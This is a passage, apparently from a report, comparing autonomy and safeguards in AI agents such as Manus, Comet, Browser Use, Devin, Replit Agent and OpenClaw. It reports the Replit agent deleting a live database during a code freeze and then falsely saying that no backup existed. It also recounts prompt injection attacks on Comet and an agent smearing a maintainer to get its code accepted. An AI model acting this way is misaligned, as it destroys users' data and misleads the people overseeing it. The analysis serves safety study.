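With My Computer, a bad command could damage the user's own files, so Manus lost the main advantage of its original design. It responded with the kind of approval prompt it had built its cloud product to avoid. *Introducing My Computer* promised that every terminal command would need explicit approval. It described the user as the commander and Manus as the executor, and said, "That relationship will never change."

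The approval rule soon changed. According to an undated Manus help article, *What is the "My Computer" feature capable of?*, once the user has authorized a folder, the agent runs commands automatically and asks only about sensitive commands. By November 2026, the desktop app, renamed Manus Studio, defaulted to a mode called "Approve for me". In this mode, the agent works freely in the task's folder, and an automatic review decides whether it can use the network or change files elsewhere. The review blocks high-risk actions, such as sending private keys to the internet, and an action doesn't run if its review can't finish.

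This brings Manus close to Codex and Claude Code. But OpenAI and Anthropic have published how many dangerous actions their reviewers miss, while the Studio guide gives no such number.

The guide discloses two weaknesses. First, according to Manus, the approval modes restrict what commands can change but not what they can read, so a command may open any file that the user's account can open. Whether a private file leaves the computer then depends on the reviewer, or on the user if they chose to approve requests personally. Second, if a user selects "Full access" when starting one task, it becomes the default for new tasks, although Manus shows a warning before the switch and recommends the mode only for fully trusted tasks. A user who wanted full access for one task could therefore remove the limits on the next without thinking about it.

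An authorized phone can control the computer from anywhere, provided the computer stays awake. In April 2026, Manus began offering Cloud Computer, a rented machine for work that has to continue around the clock. Unlike the temporary sandbox, it never switches off, and Manus advertises that anything set up on it keeps running while the customer sleeps.

### Eight months with Meta

Meta announced on December 29, 2025, that it was buying Manus. *Manus 2.0独立回归，直面大厂Agent竞争* (吕, 2026) puts the reported value at $2 billion to $3 billion. In April 2026 the Chinese office that reviews foreign investment prohibited the purchase on grounds of national security, not the safety of the agent, and ordered the companies to undo it.

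In August Manus told users it would delete data some of them had created since the day of the purchase, and gave them until August 23 to make backups. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reported that the company attributed this to regulations in certain parts of the world but didn't name them. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that Manus became independent again on September 1 under its original founders.

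The episode complicates any comparison of labs with startups, because Manus launched My Computer and Cloud Computer while it belonged to Meta, which trains its own frontier models. Manus kept its brand and ran its own products during that time, so these launches probably reflect the founders' judgment more than Meta's. The episode also shows that customers who save their logins on an agent company's servers are trusting any future owner of the company too.

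### Manus 2.0 and agents with a wallet

Manus 2.0, released on September 28, 2026, lets a new email, a calendar event or a message in Slack or Notion start a task. Before that, users could schedule tasks for set times. The new triggers carry the same risk from outsiders as the ones OpenAI had added to ChatGPT Work a month earlier.

The company also opened early access to Cue, a separate app for personal agents, again by invitation. Each agent has its own email address, phone number, wallet and computer, according to Founder Park's *Manus 独立后首次大更新，发布 2.0 版本，推出 Personal Agent 应用 Cue*. An agent can answer the user's calls and leave a summary, order food after the user scans a restaurant's QR code, and pay for things within a budget the user sets.

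The budget works much like the spending limits in AP2. An agent with $50 in its wallet can't lose more than $50 of the user's money through that wallet. A separate email address also helps, because a hijacked agent doesn't automatically have access to the user's whole inbox. Neither limit covers what the agent tells other people. Cue agents can message outsiders directly, and a wrong promise to a landlord or client could cost far more than the budget.

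## Comet and Browser Use: startup browser agents

Perplexity released Comet, a web browser, to a limited group of users on July 9, 2025. An assistant in its side panel can answer questions about a page or operate the page itself. According to Bloomberg's *Perplexity Debuts AI Browser on Mobile, Extending Google Rivalry* (2025), a broad release for Mac and Windows followed in October. Comet's first users had a browser agent before Anthropic began piloting Claude for Chrome in August and OpenAI released Atlas in October.

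### An agent inside the user's accounts

Comet runs on the user's own computer, unlike Operator and the original Manus, which worked in remote browsers. When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie that identifies them, then treats whatever the browser does as coming from that person. An agent inside the browser can therefore read email or place an order without a password.

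Perplexity's servers still direct Comet's work. According to a U.S. appeals court ruling quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), when a user asks for an item on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity and receives instructions for navigating the site. TestingCatalog's *Comet update centralizes data controls with Privacy Snapshot* reports that Comet keeps credentials on the user's device and sends the servers only minimal context. Storing credentials locally makes it harder to steal a password from Perplexity, but it doesn't stop the agent from misusing an account the user is already logged in to.

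If a user who is logged in to a shop, a bank and an email account asks the browser's agent to find the cheapest toaster, the agent needs only the shop, but a prompt injection on a review site could send it to the other two. The possible damage (*D* in the formula for expected harm) therefore depends on every account that is open, even when the task is small. A cloud agent could do much less harm with the same request if the user had logged it in only to the shop.

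Comet may also have been able to act outside the browser. The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry records criticism of a hidden interface that could run commands on the user's operating system. By contrast, OpenAI did not let the agent in Atlas run code or use other apps.

### What Comet did without asking

Perplexity advertised Comet for "everything that can be delegated", including inboxes, groceries and personal finances. OpenAI had treated some of these tasks as too sensitive to leave to its agent, Operator, which handled email only while the user watched and refused bank transfers.

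Staufer and colleagues placed Comet at L4 to L5, the highest autonomy rating in their index. They couldn't decide between the two levels because they had never seen Comet ask for approval. They also found almost no opportunity to give the agent feedback or take over during a task. The browser changed its tint while the agent worked, and a sidebar listed each action so users could follow along. Users could also pause or stop the agent at any time, but stopping it is a poor substitute for correcting it, because the user may then have to finish the job by hand.

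In November 2025, Perplexity announced an update that required the user's approval before Comet clicked links, filled in forms or extracted data from a page (Holguin, 2025, *Perplexity Comet Assistant adds advanced multitasking and user permission controls*). Comet remembered the answer for the rest of the task. The update also let the agent do more on its own, working across several tabs and collecting data from online portals in the background. Perplexity reported a 23% improvement in successful task completion.

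Chief executive Aravind Srinivas then announced that Comet would ask before sensitive actions, according to LatestLY's *Perplexity Comet Update*. The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety* gives logging in and making a purchase as examples, so it is unclear whether sending an email also counts. Perplexity compared the new behavior to the judgment of a trusted human aide.

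Permission to use a page protects the user much less than a prompt at checkout, because the user grants it before knowing what the agent will do. It can't stop a mistake the agent makes 20 steps later. Only a prompt at the purchase could have prevented an error like Operator's $31 egg order.

The Index and Perplexity therefore give conflicting accounts of the last weeks of 2025. The Index covers information up to December 31, but its entry lists approval requirements for Comet as "Not applicable" and mentions neither change. The researchers may have examined approvals before November. Another part of the entry mentions BrowseSafe, a defense against prompt injection that Perplexity introduced late in the year, but the researchers divided the fields among several experts. They also did no experimental testing, according to AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, so they could have missed a prompt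 that appeared only at checkout.

The Index is the better evidence for July to October, and it suggests that Comet usually acted without asking. Perplexity had a stated rule from November, but it doesn't appear to have published confirmation recall or any other measure of how often Comet follows the rule.

*Perplexity Comet Agent Security Risks*, a rating by the security vendor Adversa AI that was online in August 2026, adds to the doubt by listing "autonomous actions without approval gates" among the risks of the default consumer settings. Adversa AI assessed the configuration that Perplexity documents, so it may have overlooked the November prompts. Perplexity may also have relaxed them. Tester could settle the matter by giving a new account a few dozen purchases and emails to complete and counting the prompts.

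Companies that use Comet have more control. *Managing Comet Assistant permissions*, a Perplexity help article by Morales, explains that administrators can require employees to approve the assistant's actions case by case or offer an "Always Allow" option that removes the confirmations. They can also give the assistant full control of a website, let it only read the site, or block it there. These website settings override the general one, so if an administrator has given the assistant control of a site, it stays active there even when it is turned off in general. Read-only access still carries a risk, because an agent that can read an inbox and type on another website could be tricked into copying a private email to that website.

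### Testing before and after the launch

Perplexity hired a security company, Trail of Bits, to attack Comet before its release, although Staufer and colleagues found no outside testing of the browser. They also found no safety evaluation with published results and no documented sandbox. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes the audit, which was under way in April 2025. The testers found four prompt injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail account. Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, credited them with helping the company "identify and close these gaps before launch."

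Trail of Bits published its account in February 2026, after the Index had closed, so "None found" was a fair description of what the public could check in 2025, even though an outside firm had tested Comet. The audit and the limited first release are both signs of caution. They count for less than a system card would, because customers deciding in July 2025 whether to give Comet access to their email could not see the findings.

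The audit didn't solve the problem. In August 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser, disclosed another prompt injection weakness in Comet. Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* explains that Comet passed text from web pages to its model without separating it from the user's instructions. Trail of Bits had traced its findings to a similar cause, the failure to treat outside content as untrusted. Perplexity may have blocked the attacks it knew about without fixing the underlying weakness.

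Perplexity tried to fix the vulnerability Brave had reported, but Willison noted that Brave later found the fixes could be bypassed. Brave had a commercial interest in the story, since it was developing its own browser agent. Willison also doubted that Brave's proposed remedy, clearly separating the user's instructions from the page's content, would be as easy as it sounded. Language models process both as text, and no developer has found a reliable way to make them follow only the user's instructions.

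Perplexity later responded with BrowseSafe and published research on prompt injection. The company acknowledges that agents working in logged-in email, banking and business accounts create an "unexplored attack surface" (The Decoder, *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*, 2025). Staufer and colleagues credit the research but point out that it doesn't include safety results for Comet itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rates at which attacks on their browser agents succeeded, which helps customers judge the risk even though some of the rates were embarrassing.

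### Browser Use and the people who deploy it

Browser Use offers an open-source framework that lets a model operate a browser, and a hosted service that dates from January 2025. Programmers who use the framework write the task in a code file, connect one of several frontier models and read the result in a terminal. Customers of the hosted service type their request into a chat window. In both cases, the model works from a text version of each web page and can also run code.

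*browser-use 1.0.8*, which describes a recent version of Browser Use's framework, includes a sample program only a few lines long. The program gives the agent the task of finding how many GitHub stars the project has, runs the agent and prints the answer. It has no step where a person approves anything. That is harmless for counting stars, but a programmer could change the task to "cancel my hotel booking" and leave the rest of the program unchanged.

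The AI Agent Index rates Browser Use's autonomy at L5. Its researchers found that after assigning a task, the user could only pause or stop the run. They listed approval requirements as "None", meaning they had confirmed that there were none. They found no public information on guardrails or safety evaluations.

Browser Use recommended a sandbox at the end of 2025 but didn't require one. By default, the recent version runs the agent in a browser on the company's cloud service and shuts it down when the task ends. This keeps the agent away from the programmer's computer and existing logins. It does less to protect accounts and money that the programmer deliberately connects. Browser Use has since announced that hosted agents can pay with a customer's credit card.

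The open code also lets a programmer add the missing safeguards. Manus, which reused some of it, wrote its own rule about asking before major actions. The L5 rating therefore applies to the code a deployer starts with, and the finished product may be stricter.

A travel agency might build a booking agent with Browser Use and a Claude model. Anthropic trained the model, and Browser Use wrote the code that turns its output into clicks. The agency would decide which accounts the agent can reach and whether it asks before paying. The traveler would see only the agency's website and probably wouldn't know that the other two companies are involved. If the agency doesn't test the whole system, quite possibly nobody will.

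Staufer and colleagues found that companies supplying tools for building agents, as Browser Use does, often leave part of the safety work to their customers. This can be reasonable, because a travel agency using the tool can know whether a click on "delete" will remove a test entry or a customer's booking, and Browser Use can't. But the agency may know very little about prompt injection. OpenAI supplied some automatic checks when it sold Operator's model to developers. Browser Use could likewise include a confirmation prompt by default, which would protect the customers of deployers who never thought to add one.

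The company also advertises that it can get past "any captcha or anti-bot systems automatically". Operator handed CAPTCHAs to the user, which brought a person back into the task. Browser Use removes that interruption and overrides the wishes of website owners who have tried to keep automated visitors out.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Browser Use describes its browsers as "stealth by default", meaning that they should look like ordinary visitors to websites. Comet is also hard for websites to recognize. Browsers normally identify themselves with a short text called the user-agent string. The AI Agent Index found no published string for Comet, and outside observers reported that it used the same one as Chrome. Comet's requests also come from the user's home internet address.

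Only seven of the 30 agents in the Index had published stable identifiers that websites could verify. ChatGPT agent was the only one to sign its requests cryptographically, so that a website could confirm where they came from. A shop that recognizes an agent can add a confirmation page or watch for unusual orders. It can also block the agent, which gives developers a reason not to identify their agents.

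Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone and for refusing to stop when asked, according to Bloomberg's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

Perplexity responds that an assistant acts with the rights of its user. It had earlier defended AI assistants that ignore robots.txt, the file that tells automated visitors what to avoid on a website, by arguing that they "work just like a human assistant". In court, it argued that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users of the Comet browser", quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026). In its appeal brief, summarized in PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026), Perplexity warned that Amazon's reading of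 the law would let platforms use criminal statutes to block competing software that their customers had chosen.

A district court sided with Amazon on March 9, 2026, and ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts. It reasoned that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if the customer had agreed, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals paused the order eight days later and lifted the order on August 4. The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person", and concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon. They also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability.

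McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the ruling is narrow. It covers access under the two computer-crime laws, on the facts before the court, and leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable for Comet's actions in other ways. The judges added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Commenting on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asked where this leaves Perplexity's users. If they are the ones accessing Amazon, they may also be breaking its rules, perhaps without having read them.

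Perplexity's comparison with a human assistant supports giving Comet access to shops better than it supports concealing that Comet is an agent. A customer can send an assistant to a shop, but the assistant shouldn't pose as the customer when the shop asks. Amazon instead compares Comet to food delivery apps, which it argues should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Comet resembles both, because it runs on the customer's computer and follows the customer's request, but Perplexity's servers determine how to fulfill that request.

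The ruling may also discourage the use of cloud browsers, which are a safer design. The law firm Wilson Sonsini concludes that companies offering agents should avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their agents use, and a cloud browser makes such a connection. A developer who follows the advice would instead run the agent on the user's computer, where it may have access to every account the user has open.

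Amazon petitioned the full appeals court on August 18 to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to bar Comet on September 10, and the case continued in the district court. On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation matters because the August ruling depended on how Comet works.

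Amazon had just blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta, after Meta declined a request to stop offering access to Amazon through it. Amazon objected, among other things, that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. So Meta, like some startups, has been accused of sending an unidentified agent into another company's website.

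## Devin, Replit Agent and OpenClaw: agents for code and personal computers

New code usually does nothing until somebody adds it to a working program, while a purchase takes effect as soon as an agent makes it. Programmers, unlike shoppers, can therefore leave an agent alone for hours and judge the result at the end. The startup Cognition built its coding agent Devin around this possibility in 2024.

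### Devin: one review at the end

*Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) describes an agent that works in a sandbox with a code editor, a browser and a shell for running typed commands. The user types a request into a chat window. Devin writes a step-by-step plan, then writes the code, tests it and fixes errors. According to *Cognition emerges from stealth to launch AI software engineer Devin* (Sharmar, 2024), the user can watch the work and send corrections by chat.

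Cognition advertised Devin as the first "fully autonomous" AI software engineer, according to LeadDev's *What is Devin and can it really replace developers?* (2024). Wu described it more modestly, saying Devin would discuss design choices with the user where needed and complete tasks "for you to review".

Wu said that Devin's tasks could require thousands of decisions, far too many for a person to approve individually. At ten seconds each, 2,000 approvals would take about five and a half hours, which might be longer than writing the code by hand.

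Programmers usually review finished work through a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes to a project. The website that hosts the code shows every added and deleted line and can run the project's automated tests. The changes stay out of the main version until someone with permission accepts them. The reviewer makes one decision about the whole set and can see how the changes fit together, which is hard to do when approving commands one at a time.

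This arrangement can make even an unreliable agent fairly safe. At launch, Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues in a random quarter of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. The best earlier system resolved 1.96% without help. If Devin had submitted an attempt at every issue, a reviewer would have seen about six failures for each success. Those failures would have wasted the reviewer's time, but could not have damaged the projects unless the reviewer accepted them.

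Reviewers may become less careful as agents improve. Someone who has accepted 50 good submissions in a row may only skim the next one, as Claude Code's users did with permission prompts.

### What a review can't undo

A review at the end of a task cannot prevent effects that occur before it, and some of Devin's tasks had such effects. In Wu's examples, Devin published a website through the hosting company Netlify and generated images on Modal, which rents out computing power. The table shows what access such tasks generally need.

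| Task | Access the agent needs | What happens before the review |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug in a public project | A copy of the code and permission to propose a change | Nothing outside the sandbox |
| Fix a bug in a company's private project | The private code and permission to propose a change | The agent reads confidential code |
| Run a model on rented computers | An account and a way to pay | The agent spends money |
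| Publish a website | An account with a hosting company | The site goes online |

Devin's sandbox included a browser, so an attacker could in principle use prompt injection to steal private code or an account key. A reviewer who read only the finished code would see no trace of the theft.

Cognition decided that Devin would work without approval at each step. Customers decided much of the rest, including which projects and accounts to connect. They could also insist that a person approve the code, since GitHub lets a project's owner require an approving review. A team that lets an agent accept its own pull requests removes the human review that justified letting it work unsupervised. Wu's announcement doesn't recommend any particular permissions.

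There is little evidence about how cautious Cognition was in other ways. It put customers on a waiting list, but said this was because of limited capacity. Wu published a benchmark score but no safety tests, and ETCentric's *Startup Cognition Launches AI Software Coding Engine Devin* noted that the company had not yet allowed independent testing.

### Replit Agent and the deleted database

Replit runs a website where people build and host apps, and Replit Agent writes those apps from requests in everyday language. Many of its users are not programmers, so they can't easily review code the way Devin's customers could, but they can try the app to see whether it works.

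Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, tested Replit's agent in a 12-day experiment in July 2025, according to NDTV. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. In a July 18 post on X, reproduced by SFist (2025), he wrote that the agent had deleted his entire database during the freeze. Screenshots showed the agent acknowledging that it hadn't asked for confirmation first, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

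The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll back the deletion. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually anyway. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent also wrongly said that no backup existed. The app was a demo, though the deleted data was real, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

Press coverage gave a lot of attention to the agent's explanations. Tom's Hardware quoted its statement that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and reported that it rated the severity of the disaster at 95 out of 100. These statements are poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible account of a mistake without any reliable record of why the mistake happened. This agent had also just been wrong about the backups.

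Replit's permissions explain the incident better. At the time, each app used a single database for previews, testing and live operation, according to heise online. The agent needed permission to change that database to build and test the app, so it could also delete the live data.

The code freeze was only an instruction to the model. The model could misinterpret it, lose track of it in a long session, or fail to apply it to a database command, and no other software would then block the command. A confirmation prompt has the same weakness if the model controls when it appears. Feng and colleagues had placed Replit Agent at L3, where an agent consults the user about preferences, but an agent that consults the user about layout can still delete a table without approval.

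### What Replit changed

Chief executive Amjad Masad responded on July 20 that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible." He wrote that Replit had worked over the weekend and was starting to separate development databases from production databases, which hold the live data. It was also working on staging environments, where developers can test a change before it goes live.

Masad also announced a planning mode in which users could discuss an app with the agent without risking the code. This mode offers a way to enforce a code freeze because the agent can't make changes in it. Replit improved its rollback system too, although The Stack quotes Masad saying that users could already restore a whole project with one click. Lemkin might have avoided some of the trouble if the agent had been able to report that option correctly.

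All of these safeguards limit the damage from the model's mistakes, and they work even if it makes just as many. The agent can still wipe a development database, but that won't affect the app's customers.

According to Replit's current documentation, every app has separate development and production databases, and the agent cannot modify the production one. Users can still edit live data by hand. But when a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies to the production database any changes the agent has made to the development database's structure, including deleted columns and tables. In July 2025, Digital Watch reported that developers had to move such changes into production manually.

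The agent can therefore still affect live data indirectly. Suppose a bakery's app stores customers' phone numbers in a column that the agent considers unused. The agent deletes the column in development, where it holds only made-up numbers, and the app still works. If the owner then publishes the app without noticing, the real phone numbers could disappear. Replit advises users to check that existing data has survived a change, and it lets them restore the production database to an earlier state. But restoring the whole database to its state before publication could also remove any orders placed afterward.

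Lemkin thought he had restricted the agent in his project, but he could only ask it to change nothing. Replit decided how much autonomy it had, because the company controlled whether it could access the live data. Masad effectively accepted this when he promised to make such deletions impossible rather than advising customers to write clearer instructions.

### OpenClaw: an agent with the run of the computer

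OpenClaw gives users far more control over such permissions and far more ways to misconfigure them. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, started it as what he later called a "playground project". Its code repository dates from November 24, 2025, and had 117,532 stars on GitHub by January 30, 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms. Stars are bookmarks, so the count measures interest better than use. The project was called Clawdbot and then Moltbot before it became OpenClaw.

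Users install OpenClaw on their own computers and connect it to a model and to messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. A program called the gateway passes messages to the model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. For example, someone on a train can text the agent and have it find a contract on their home computer and send it to a colleague.

According to OpenClaw's guide *Security* (January 2026), the agent can run any shell command, read and write files, use network services, and send messages to anyone if the user connects an account such as WhatsApp. The user's settings determine what the commands can access, which on an ordinary laptop could include family photos, tax returns and saved keys to other services.

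### Strict settings that did not apply

OpenClaw's early default settings let the agent run commands on a user's computer without asking, though they looked stricter. According to OpenClaw's *Exec tool*, an early guide to running commands, the agent sent commands to a sandbox by default. Commands sent directly to the computer had to be on an approved list, or the agent would ask. But sandboxing was off by default, and with it off, commands meant for the sandbox ran directly on the computer without approval.

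By mid-April 2026, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* documentation called running commands without prompts "now the default" and labeled it "YOLO" mode. The change probably made little practical difference to users who had never adjusted the settings, but it loosened the default for anyone who had deliberately set commands to run on the computer itself and relied on OpenClaw to ask about unfamiliar ones.

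OpenClaw's security guide from that spring defends the default as "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". The maintainers assume that one trusted person controls each installation. That person owns the computer and could type the same commands, so an approval prompt for each command would mostly slow down work the owner had already requested.

This argument is weak because the owner doesn't write everything the agent reads, and the same guide warns of prompt injection even if nobody else can message the agent. Under the default settings, a successful injection could run a command on the user's computer with no approval prompt or sandbox to stop it. The maintainers usually take no action on reports of prompt injection unless the attack also gets around a safeguard such as a sandbox or an approval rule, and an installation with neither may have no safeguard to get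 around.

OpenClaw has been much stricter about who can give the agent orders. By default, a stranger who messages the agent receives a code, and the agent ignores the message until the owner approves the sender. The maintainers argue that most failures happen because someone simply asked the agent to do something and it did. They recommend first controlling who can talk to the agent, then limiting what it can reach, and assuming that an attacker can manipulate the model.

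### Warnings from the maintainers

The January guide said that running an agent with shell access was "spicy" and that no setup was perfectly secure. It described two early incidents. On the first day, a friendly tester asked the agent to list the contents of the home directory, and it posted the whole list in a group chat. Another tester told the agent that Steinberger might be lying to it and that it should look for clues on his hard drive.

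The maintainers advised users to start with the least access that would work, give the agent its own phone number, and keep it out of their everyday browser profile. They also recommended Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 because it was good at recognizing prompt injections, and warned against weaker models. OpenClaw's safety therefore depends partly on how a lab trained the underlying model, as Manus's did, but OpenClaw users decide whether to pay for the safer model.

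The guide included detailed instructions for restricting OpenClaw, but it also gave "full access, no sandbox" as a common setup for a personal agent. Users who skipped the guide got few of the restrictions it described.

Users who turn on the sandbox get substantial protection. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes a standard version that runs in Docker, with no network connection and no access to the agent's normal working folder. Users can share selected folders with it, but OpenClaw blocks common locations for passwords and keys. Users can also sandbox only group chats and other secondary conversations, while their own main chat keeps full access to the computer. The gateway always runs outside the sandbox.

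These restrictions also make a personal assistant much less useful. An agent can't install the software it needs for a task without a network connection, or find a user's contract without access to their files.

### Work that nobody requested

OpenClaw also started work on its own. Every 30 minutes, a feature called the heartbeat prompted the model to check whether anything needed attention. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026) shows that the feature was already on by default in mid-January and that the agent sent any resulting message to the user's most recent chat.

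An agent that runs every half hour runs 48 times a day, or 17,520 times a year. If one run in 10,000 (an invented rate) led to a harmful action, a user could expect one or two a year without having asked for anything. If command prompts were off, the user might learn of the action only afterward.

The maintainers first restricted heartbeat messages: in version 2026.2.24, they stopped heartbeat runs from messaging individuals, including the owner, but let the runs continue. They soon made this block a setting that users could change. By July, the agent sent no heartbeat messages by default, although the runs were still on. These changes reduced the risk of embarrassing or unwanted messages but did not limit what the agent could do on the computer during a run.

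An apparently later version replaces the heartbeat with a scheduled job called "Proactive check", which also runs every 30 minutes. OpenClaw creates the job once, during setup, and doesn't recreate it if the user deletes it. This gives users a clearer choice, but the agent still starts work on its own unless they delete the job.

### Which defaults became stricter

OpenClaw tightened several other defaults during 2026. In January, the gateway required a password or token only if one had been set. The setup wizard set one automatically, but without one, any program on the same computer could connect and change the agent's settings. By spring, the gateway refused all connections until the user had set up authentication. Version 2026.3.31 began blocking plugins by default when a scan found critically dangerous code.

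| Default | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands on the user's computer | Ran without prompts while the sandbox was off | Still run without prompts in November |
| Approval requests that nobody answers | Command could still run (May) | OpenClaw blocks the command (November) |
| Connections to the gateway | Open to local programs if the user set no password or token (January) | Authentication required (spring) |
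| Self-started runs | Every 30 minutes, with messages to the last chat (January) | Every 30 minutes, with no messages sent (July) |

The maintainers left the most powerful permission almost unchanged. In both the May documentation and the November edition of *Exec approvals*, commands run without prompts by default. The change to unanswered requests therefore affects only people who have turned prompts on. It makes those prompts more useful, because a request the user doesn't answer, for example while asleep, no longer counts as approved.

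### A safer mode that users have to choose

OpenClaw has added an automated action review, described in *Safer Than YOLO*, that is similar to those in Codex and Claude Code. Commands on the user's approved list run immediately. A model reviews the others and can approve a low-risk command for a single run. If the command is riskier or unclear, or if the review fails, OpenClaw asks the user. By November, the model could also approve medium-risk commands, or refuse a command and give the agent a reason.

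The reviewer can be a different model from the agent's, so a user could run a cheap model on their own computer for ordinary work and have a stronger one check the commands. OpenClaw's announcement doesn't include the share of dangerous commands the reviewer misses, so users can't compare this reviewer with those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

"We are not changing the default today," OpenClaw's maintainers wrote. They said they might make the reviewed mode the default later if it proved useful, but they wanted to protect people "without taking away operator choice". Changing the default would preserve that choice, since users could still switch back to YOLO mode. OpenClaw's guide to permission modes already recommends the reviewed mode, which is stricter than the current default, for coding agents.

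OpenClaw's August release notes, *v2026.8.1*, describe finer controls. Users can give each session read-only, guarded or workspace access, but only administrators can grant full access. Users can also approve a recurring command once and revoke that approval later. Existing sessions kept their old permissions, so people who had been using OpenClaw since January didn't get the new limits automatically.

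### Who decided for OpenClaw?

OpenClaw's maintainers chose the defaults, but they had no contract with the people who installed it, and its open-source license disclaims any warranty. Users supplied the accounts and the computer, often without studying the settings. Another company trained the model. If an agent acts on a malicious email during a heartbeat run, none of them requested or approved the action, though they all helped make it possible.

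Agents can affect people who never chose to use them. In February 2026 Willison described an agent that had publicly attacked an open-source maintainer's reputation to pressure them into accepting its code. He asked people running "something like OpenClaw" not to let their agents do this. Reviewing finished code does not prevent such attacks, because rejecting the code does not cut off the agent's internet access.

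On February 15, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Steinberger was joining the company. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reports that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and remain open source with OpenAI's support. MacStories' *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI* quotes Steinberger as saying that OpenAI already sponsored the project and had promised to let him spend time on it.

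OpenAI therefore supports a project whose default resembles the full-access setting that OpenAI advises Codex users against. The sponsorship doesn't show that OpenAI approved of that default, and the foundation is meant to keep OpenClaw independent. But the arrangement makes it harder to treat OpenClaw as entirely separate from the labs, especially since its maintainers modeled their automated reviewer on the one in Codex.

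Steinberger wrote that his next goal was to build an agent that even his mother could use, which would need "a lot more thought on how to do it safely" (quoted in *OpenClaw and OpenAI*, 2026). He evidently didn't think OpenClaw was ready for people like her, but anyone could install it, and nine months later it still ran commands by default without asking.

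## How to measure the autonomy a product grants

OpenClaw clearly grants more autonomy than Operator. OpenClaw runs commands on its owner's computer without asking, while Operator asked before most purchases and worked in a browser in an OpenAI data center. Most pairs of products are harder to rank. Replit Agent asked its users about an app's design, yet in July 2025 it could delete a live database without approval. Manus rarely asks about anything but is supposed to stop before it sends an email.

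Five kinds of measure can help with such comparisons.

| Measure | What to record | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding documents | The lowest and highest level, from L1 to L5, that fit the description | The role the developer planned for the user | Whether the product behaves as described |
| Inspecting code | A score for each of several attributes, such as whether the agent can run code | Defaults and fixed limits | Habits the model learned in training |
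| Running the same tasks | Confirmation recall = consequential actions the agent asked about ÷ all consequential actions; needless prompt rate = harmless actions it asked about ÷ all harmless actions | How often the agent asks, and whether it asks at the right moments | Whether the user's answer prevents any harm |
| Usage data | For example, sessions with full automatic approval ÷ all sessions | The autonomy people really give their agents | How much of it is the developer's doing |
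| Harm stopped | Harmful actions stopped ÷ harmful actions attempted | Protection | The cost to useful work |

Strictly speaking, the last of these measures protection rather than autonomy. It belongs in the comparison because a product would otherwise look closely supervised even if its users approved every prompt without reading it.

### Reading the documents

Coding documents takes few resources, and it works for products that no longer exist. For the AI Agent Index, seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each of 30 agents. Each researcher handled the same kinds of field for every agent, which made it less likely that some products were judged more strictly than others. A second person reviewed each entry and disagreed with the first on 37 of the 1,350 fields, or 2.7%.

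That figure may overstate how consistently people choose autonomy levels. The reviewers were checking existing answers, and two people who read the same documents separately might choose different levels more often. Many of the 45 fields are also simple facts, such as the price or release date, which leave little room for disagreement.

The levels only rank autonomy. L4 is not twice as autonomous as L2, so averaging levels makes little sense, and Staufer and colleagues sensibly gave many products a range. But a range can be very wide. They note that one product may offer ordinary chat at L1 and a research mode at L3 to L5. Unless the coder names the setting each level describes, comparing the top of one product's range with the bottom of another's can produce almost any ranking.

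For platforms on which customers build their own agents, the Index rated the most capable version a customer could readily set up. This is a good way to study what might go wrong, but the default at launch may be much stricter. The Index also included only agents at L2 or above and excluded those that only write code, so it can't show how common very cautious products are.

Feng and colleagues propose replacing some of this reading with an *assisted evaluation*. A tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it succeeds often enough, it counts as L5. If not, the tester starts answering requests for approval (L4), then adds feedback and preferences (L3), and so on. The agent's level is the first one at which it succeeds often enough.

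This would be a useful test of how much help an agent needs, but it mixes autonomy with competence. An incompetent agent that never asks for anything would keep failing and might receive a low autonomy level, or none, even though its developer lets it do everything alone.

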